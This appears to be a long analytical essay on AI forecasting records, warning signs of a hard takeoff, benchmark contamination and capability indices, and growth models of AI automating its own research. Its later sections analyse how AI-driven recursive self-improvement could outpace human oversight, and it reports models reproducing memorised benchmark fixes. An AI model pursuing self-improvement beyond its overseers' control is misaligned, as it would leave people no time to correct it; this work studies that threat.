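| Milestone | Survey | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2016 | 2022 | 2019, disputed |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2016 | 2028 | 2026, disputed |
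| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2016 | 2034 | No public demonstration |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025, disputed |
| Fine-tune a language model from a one-sentence request | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | 2025 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2023 | 2035 | 2025 for papers with published code, otherwise disputed |
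| Solve a famous open mathematical problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026, disputed |

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the first survey, so the Go question required something harder, winning without millions of practice games. The StarCraft question required a program to play from video of the screen, but AlphaStar received data directly from the game. It also never beat the world champion in a formal match.

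The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged a pace that would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, while the fastest men need almost 13. However, no elite runner has raced a robot over 5 km on open streets. A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The model took the test a year late, when the problems were already public.

The survey's fine-tuning task was to train an existing model further to raise its score on a chosen benchmark. Agents did this in PostTrainBench, a December 2025 test that gave them a small model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one chip. It is less clear whether agents have met the replication milestone. By December 2025, an agent could reproduce most results in CORE-Bench, which supplies the original code. In OpenAI's PaperBench, which withholds the code, the best agent earned only 21% of the marks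 in April 2025, but that result is too old to show whether the models of late 2026 meet the milestone.

Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities graded the 2016 forecasts six and a half years after they were made. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023), he judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while the researchers had expected about nine by then. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* called the forecasts "just right" based on the same totals.

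Predicting how many milestones will be reached is easier than predicting which ones. Levermore tested the researchers' predictions of individual milestones with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. They would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.26).

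When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, which he took as a sign that the researchers knew roughly which areas would advance first. A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who also expected nine successes but gave every milestone the same 28% chance, and so would have scored 0.22. Another copy of Levermore's analysis gives the researchers 0.21, so their advantage over this forecaster was small at best. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

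### Forecasting contests

AI researchers know the technology but rarely practise forecasting, whereas forecasting contests reward accuracy and some recruit people who have predicted well before. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prize money for predicting AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from high-school competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, nearly three years earlier than the forecasters had expected.

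The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They predicted a score of 57%, and the actual score was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

Between June and October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) made and debated predictions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the institute scored the early results in 2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress. Experts had given a 21.4% chance to the progress that occurred on MATH and 25% to the progress on MMLU, while superforecasters had given 9.3% and 7.2%. Both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

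The institute then set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three. But *Introducing LEAP* misreported one result, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected this after a reader pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it would have given the same answer.

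The panel's early record on coding was poor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on a hard programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so four years of expected progress had again taken a fraction of that time. The benchmark's questions change, so later scores could be lower.

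Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for predictions of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened in April, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which was faster progress than the experts predicted. In 2022, the experts had been the ones predicting faster progress. METR published a result for a stronger model on 8 May, before the survey closed, so only some respondents had seen it when they answered.

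A larger and less selective group did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 volunteers, made around the start of 2025, with the results at the end of the year:

| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
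| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of these respondents expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030, yet the median revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure. Epoch AI notes that the starting revenue figure was several months old, but that explains only part of the error. Several benchmark scores also jumped when OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered afterwards had a much easier forecast to make.

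### The Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day, six-problem contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. They staked their reputations as forecasters but no money. An early gold would count somewhat in favour of Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

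In the 2022 tournament, experts gave an 8.6% chance of gold by 2025 and superforecasters 2.3%. Their median dates were 2030 and 2035.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took days. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. AI abilities were still uneven. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports both Google's gold medal and the finding that a top model could read a clock face correctly only about half the time.

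Yudkowsky's 16% forecast was 0.84 away from the outcome, so its Brier score on this single question is 0.84 squared, or about 0.71.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.00 |

All four did far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Yudkowsky did best, but one event can't show that he is the better forecaster. If the true chance was 10%, then over many such questions a forecaster who always said 16% would average 0.094, barely better than the 0.096 for one who always said 2.3%. Yudkowsky gave the event in the bet twice the probability that Christiano did, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally would now favor Yudkowsky by two to one on that kind of question.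 That is a modest shift, and he too thought gold was unlikely.

In July 2026, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), and by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that a computer could check. In November, AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

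The 2023 survey's forecast for such a solution was 2050. The survey question required AI to solve the problem without further human input, so whether this proof qualifies depends on how much people contributed to it. Even in 2025, experts disagreed about a looser version of the question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates ranging from 30% among the more sceptical to 81% among the more optimistic.

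AI solved contest problems before famous open ones, roughly as forecasters had expected, but the gap between the two was much shorter than they had predicted. Someone watching for Olympiad gold as an early warning of AI that could do major mathematics would have had 16 months' notice.

### AI 2027 and Cotra's forecasts

Some forecasters have published sequences of dated predictions. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It predicted scores of 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified for August 2025. At the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61% and 82%.

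Readers disagreed about whether that was a near miss. The OSWorld result came from a revised version of the benchmark, and the coding score came from running several attempts in parallel and choosing the best. A forecast that allowed about five months for progress that takes six is off by roughly 20%. A 20% error matters little for a date a few months away but much more for one several years away.

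AI 2027 is a scenario that places the arrival of a superhuman programmer in March 2027. Its authors graded its predictions in early 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028. The authors had said from the start that the scenario was faster than their median expectation.

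A scenario built from the most likely next steps will tend to be too fast. Suppose each of ten steps most often takes a month, but occasional long delays raise the average to a month and a half. A scenario that gives every step its most common length lasts ten months, when the full sequence should take about fifteen. Even readers who rejected the later chapters mostly accepted the predictions for 2025, so the near success of those predictions is weak evidence about whether AI will take over research in 2027.

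AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also entered the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members came 10th, 16th and 41st out of about 400. Overestimating progress on a benchmark of software or AI research hurt each of their scores the most.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made ten predictions for 2026 in January and scored them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence. For each of five areas, she had chosen one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance:

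- **Games:** AI had finished Pokémon (80%) but did not yet play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours of practice (20%).
- **Logistics:** It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party (80%), and it was far from organising a wedding for 100 guests (20%).
- **Video:** A coherent four-minute film from a single paragraph (80%) looked likely by December. A ten-minute film fit for a festival (20%) had not appeared.
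- **Game design:** AI could probably make a simple visual novel (80%) but not an excellent text adventure (20%).
- **Mathematics:** AI had solved the hardest Olympiad problem (80%). It had also produced results worthy of a top journal (20%), though critics doubted that it could write the paper unaided.

Cotra's probabilities implied that five of the ten would come true by the end of December. Three or four had done so by mid-August, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts. She estimated that AI was reaching these tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Cotra warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI. She also relied heavily on two AI models to judge the results, and they gave conflicting judgments on the birthday party task.

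### Do the errors run one way?

The record offers better evidence that forecasters expect milestones in benchmarks and mathematics too late than that they expect milestones in robotics and practical use too early, though many people who follow AI believe both.

Since 2016, forecasters have mostly expected milestones in mathematics to come later than they did, often by decades. Some earlier predictions were far too early. When Simon and Newell made their chess forecast in 1957, they also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Recent forecasters have learned from their mistakes to some extent. The median forecast for MATH in 2021 was about a quarter of the actual score, while the one for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exact.

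On other benchmarks the errors are mixed. Forecasters expected too little in cybersecurity and too much in software repair within the same year.

The evidence on robots is mixed too. Researchers in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and Asterisk noted in 2023 that none could. But robots seem to have outrun people two years earlier than the researchers expected. The worst forecasts about self-driving cars came from company executives, who were also trying to attract investors and customers.

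Some forecasts of AI's practical use were too optimistic, and others were too cautious. AI still can't run a wedding, and robotaxis took far longer than their makers promised, yet AI companies' revenue grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected. But people can pay for AI long before it does a whole job reliably by itself.

Part of the apparent pattern comes from when the forecasts fall due. By 2026, a milestone that researchers expected in 2050 could have arrived early but cannot yet be late, while one expected in 2022 can already be overdue. In 2016, researchers gave mathematics some of the latest dates and laundry one of the earliest, so the first observable errors were bound to make them look too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about robots. Timing can't explain everything, since the 2023 survey's forecast for a famous open problem was 27 years away and the proof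 took three. But a fair test has to include the long-range forecasts that have not come true, such as the one for Go.

Forecasting errors aren't independent, because one advance in training language models can raise scores in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity together. Ten forecasts that were too low may therefore reflect a single mistake. In a review drafted mainly by language models under human direction, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to tell how far to trust its methods.

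Adding a fixed correction to every forecast would therefore be a mistake. There is a good case for giving early arrival a higher probability than the surveys do for tasks whose results a computer can check easily, which include much of the engineering in AI research. The case is weaker for the task of judging which research is worth doing, and the surveys' forecasts for research are hard to use as they stand. In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to carry out and write up a good machine-learning study by 2042, eight years before they expected it to solve a famous problem in mathematics.

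## What makes a milestone informative?

How much we should learn from a milestone depends on how much more likely it is when a hard takeoff is near than when it isn't. Predicting when AI will reach the milestone is a separate problem. A forecaster in 2010 could have correctly predicted the date of every later AI victory at a game and still learned little from those victories about how close a takeoff was.

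### The worth of a sign

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the sign if a takeoff is near ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff is near, which is odds of 1 to 9. They give AI winning a certain game a 60% chance if a takeoff is near and a 50% chance if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, so the win changes the odds to 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. AI choosing fruitful research directions for a year without help might be a strong research sign. If its probabilities in the same two cases are 50% and 10%, the ratio is 5, and the odds become 5 to 9, or about 36%.

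| Sign | Chance if takeoff is near | Chance if not | Estimate if it appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game win | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| Strong research sign | 50% | 10% | 36% | 6% |
| Astonishing but unrelated feat | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The last row shows that surprise alone isn't evidence of a takeoff, because a feat can be equally unlikely whether or not a takeoff is near.

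The more often a sign would appear without a takeoff, the weaker the evidence it can provide. A sign that would appear half the time without a takeoff has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, because it can't appear more than 100% of the time before one. That would raise a 10% probability of takeoff to at most about 18%. Five independent game wins with a ratio of 1.2 each would together raise it from 10% to about 22%. If one new training method produced all five, they would be little more informative than a single win.

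### Why many milestones had ratios near 1

Specialised methods were enough to win most of the famous games, so the wins were likely whether or not general AI was close. Developers also target well-known tests, which makes success more likely in either case. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used models' results across many benchmarks to predict their scores on each one. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on a test involving images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different skills. Training a model to write code is reasonable, but it makes the model's coding score less informative about its other abilities.

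Sometimes a test's problems or answers end up in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, and the original fixes are public too. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons that *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of some of the problems or fixes. Gemini reproduced the exact fix for one task, including its line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

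Many of the problems were also unfair. OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test rejected any repair that did not use a function name the problem never mentioned. Those flaws affect about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that had not already seen the answers would probably not score much above 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, and further gains could easily have come from memorized answers.

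OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* has since withdrawn the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of these tasks are broken too. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some had tests so lax that incomplete repairs could pass. Models did improve over those months, but the scores don't show by how much, so the rise isn't reliable evidence of the kind of acceleration that might precede a takeoff.

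Even when an AI passes a test fairly, its success may not carry over to real work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the bug.

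METR doesn't consider this gap a limit on what AI can do, because the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. Newer tests also come closer to measuring real work. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote the benchmark's tasks and defined what they would accept into their own projects. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. A high score on FrontierCode is a better sign than one on SWE-bench Verified, because working code that nobody would use can't earn it.

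### Ceiling and floor

One success doesn't show that a model is reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each was 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on this stricter measure.

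Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, which is what it can do at least once, from its floor, which is what it does every time. A milestone usually records the ceiling, but unsupervised research depends heavily on the floor, because one unnoticed mistake can spoil all the later work that relies on it.

Some errors are random slips, while others recur on every try. Asking a model again can expose a random slip but not a recurring error. On average across the 18 models, each kind accounted for about half of the shortfall on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were mostly recurring. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time because it tended to fail the same few questions on every try.

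These results are weak evidence that a takeoff is far off. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions (one per group), which is worse than the best models did on a single try across the full set. Errors in interpreting images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and AI research relies much less on that skill than on code and mathematics. On groups that tested arithmetic and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the strict measure.

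### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Oren Etzioni tried to choose milestones that would be more informative than a game win. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints the article with a critic's replies. Etzioni rejected games because people did most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution. He also rejected the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell a computer from a human in conversation, because an AI that passed it would already have reached human level. He proposed four earlier signs, which he called "canaries". By December 2026, AI had met them to very different degrees.

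**Conversation.** Etzioni said that a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would count as a canary. When he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, Alexa had no answer. Chatbots now hold substantive dialogues routinely, and Ho and colleagues expect that models such as o3 would ace WinoGrande, a collection of puzzles like the trophy one. An online reader of the article had warned that developers could train for fixed-format puzzles more easily than for open conversation with an expert questioner.

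Self-driving cars would count as a milestone only if they drove as well as people. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, but they still mishandle freeway roadworks, so AI has only partly met this standard.

An AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues at roughly a human doctor's level. In a 2025 study by Tao Tu and colleagues at Google, a language model held typed consultations with actors playing patients and diagnosed them more accurately than primary-care doctors did. The consultations covered much of the interview but not physical examinations or care over months.

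**Formulating learning problems.** People decide what they need to learn, plan how to learn it and gather the examples. Etzioni thought machines were far from doing this, and his critic, who was much more worried about AI, agreed that it probably wouldn't happen within ten years. By 2025, AI agents could plan and carry out another model's training from a one-sentence request, though people still supplied the request.

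The conversation canary had a lower ratio than Etzioni expected because a model could learn to converse from human writing long before it could run a research programme. Self-driving cars have a low ratio for a software takeoff, which doesn't require them. Formulating learning problems is the best of the four because it is part of the work AI would have to take over to improve itself.

Etzioni argued that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic replied that a canary can't both show that human-level AI is close and leave plenty of time before it arrives. Preparation might take many years, so waiting for a canary would be like refusing to fund pandemic planning until a local epidemic had begun. Chatbots became good at conversation at least four years ago, so that canary did leave time to prepare. But a sign that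 appears long before a takeoff tends to be weak evidence that one is near, and automatic problem formulation may leave much less time.

Etzioni also treated the fact that no canaries had collapsed as evidence that human-level AI was far away. That inference works only if the canaries would probably collapse before human-level AI arrived. An AI company could automate its research before AI doctors exist, so their absence provides little reassurance.

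### Mapping what depends on what

Etzioni picked his canaries by personal judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a procedure for finding them, which starts with a choice of event to watch for and then has three steps:

1. **Ask experts what is missing.** Organisers ask specialists about limits they know from their own work. A machine-learning researcher can describe where current methods fail but has no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI. Each limitation becomes a milestone.
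2. **Map the dependencies.** The experts draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. They discuss disagreements and vote if necessary.
3. **Find the canaries.** These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone applied this to human-level AI as the event, interviewing 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience. Their map has an arrow from handling abstract concepts to reasoning about things that can't be observed, and another from there to understanding causes. From it they identified three candidate canaries. The first was "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, which they thought would help AI learn continually and revise old conclusions. The second was the ability to break observations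 into abstract parts and recombine them. The third was the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

The method makes assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge a particular arrow. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew this map themselves, without the group of experts the method calls for, and they describe it as far from definitive. They also point out that a canary might lead to very rapid progress, leaving little time to prepare, and that a good map could help developers reach dangerous abilities sooner.

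The three candidates also lack tests, and a milestone is useful as a warning only if observers can tell when it has been reached. According to the map, mathematical reasoning depends on abstract, recombinable representations. AI is now excellent at mathematics, so if the map is right, it must already have acquired those representations, yet nobody reported it when it happened.

Which milestones are informative also depends on the event being predicted. If the event is recursive self-improvement, skill at AI research would lead to almost every other milestone, because a system with that skill could work on its own remaining weaknesses. That is a reason to track research ability directly instead of waiting for AI that can drive cars or practice medicine.

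### Combining many benchmarks

Another approach is to track many tests at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, turns their scores into a single number for each model. No model has taken every test, so the method has to compare models that took different ones. It borrows a technique from school examinations and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

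where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit the whole table of scores. A model rates higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder if capable models do badly on it. Models that took several of the same tests connect the rest of the table.

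Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, shows what the slope does:

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A rise across many benchmarks is better evidence of improved general ability than a rise on one, because a leak or a specialised method can easily raise one score but is unlikely to raise most of them together. For example, a model with a true capability of 140 might score 72% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to a capability of 150, because the answers had leaked into its training data. If it scored 39% on WeirdML, which corresponds to 140, an estimate based on both scores would fall in between. With dozens of benchmarks, the leak would affect the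 estimate much less.

Ho and colleagues, who described an earlier version of the index, checked how well it predicted METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete. Their combined score explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average each time. But time horizons also come from tests, so the result doesn't show that the index predicts performance at work.

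General ability can improve without a takeoff. Companies such as Anthropic use an index mainly to see whether progress is speeding up, which is harder to detect than improvement itself. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so an alarm is at most 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, times as likely when progress has accelerated as when it hasn't. If the estimated probability of acceleration was 10% beforehand, an alarm could raise it to no more than 23%.

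A real acceleration can also have a cause other than AI improving itself. In the historical data, the method detected that progress became 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024. Much of that probably came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone looking for a takeoff would have to rule out such causes before concluding that AI was speeding up its own development.

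### What an index leaves out

An index reflects the biases of its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. Adding more benchmarks reduces errors that affect only a few of them, but not errors they share. If most benchmarks reward answers that a program can check, the index will overstate progress on work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

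A single number can also hide an uneven mix of skills. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) argues that no single scale can rank both correctly. It estimates four abilities instead, including one for long practical tasks, which is the most relevant to automated research. But only 6% of its table of scores is filled, so the estimates rely on added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the last.

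The index's units are uncertain too. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. Whether AI progress has doubled in speed may therefore depend partly on how statisticians built the scale.

Few benchmarks test how well AI chooses research directions, and this is the most serious gap for anyone watching for a takeoff. If AI became excellent at choosing them, the index might stay on its old trend until the resulting research had produced better models, and by then the takeoff might already have begun.

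## What would turn automated research into a hard takeoff?

Even fully automated AI research would lead to a hard takeoff only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. That would depend on how quickly research gets harder and how heavily it relies on things that AI can't easily multiply, such as chips and time. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate whether improvements would speed up in this way, and their results disagree.

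### The feedback loop

Better AI enlarges the research workforce, because a company can run more AI researchers, or faster and more skilled ones, on the chips it already has. The larger workforce then produces better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run a workforce of 20 million AI researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat this as one researcher's working day. Their estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

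The usual model of this loop comes from the economist Charles Jones, who developed it in 1995 for the whole economy. In the AI version, A is the level of software. If a company needs half as much computation as before to get the same performance, A has doubled. L is the amount of research labour. The model assumes that

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

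While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, L grows in proportion to A, because software that needs half the computation lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to speed up.

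Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of A after full automation takes 12 months. If r is 2, then β is 0.5, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 8.5 months. If r is 0.7, then β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 16 months.

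| Doubling | Length if r = 2 | Length if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 6 months | 21.7 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 29.3 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 39.4 months |
| All five | 2.8 years | 9.9 years |

With r at 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, because software can only get so efficient, and r must fall below 1 before software reaches that limit. With r at 0.7, AI still does all the research and improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes more than 14 years. Good left this possibility out of his argument for an intelligence explosion.

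### Diminishing returns

In fields from agriculture to computer chips, ideas have become harder to find, and keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out, for example, that removing duplicated text from training data works only once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that an automated workforce could grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which requires r to be above 1.

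The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, they compared growth in the number of published papers, used as a measure of research effort, with how fast each field had reduced the computation needed for a given result. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models ran from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields started well below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38.

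Paper counts are a poor measure of effort because ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique developed largely in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Their estimates of λ came out above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They consider this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

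They also estimated r without counting papers. If software progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field improved about threefold. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight and staff one third, r is about 0.96. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

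Chan and colleagues calculated how fast AI would improve if the estimates based on papers were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent software progress, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. AI would then be improving more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This would happen only if AI already does all the research, r stays at its estimated level, and nothing else slows progress.

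The calculation also uses the λ that Ho and Whitfill find unrealistic. With λ at 1 and the same r of about 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17, which would still leave very little time to pass laws or negotiate treaties.

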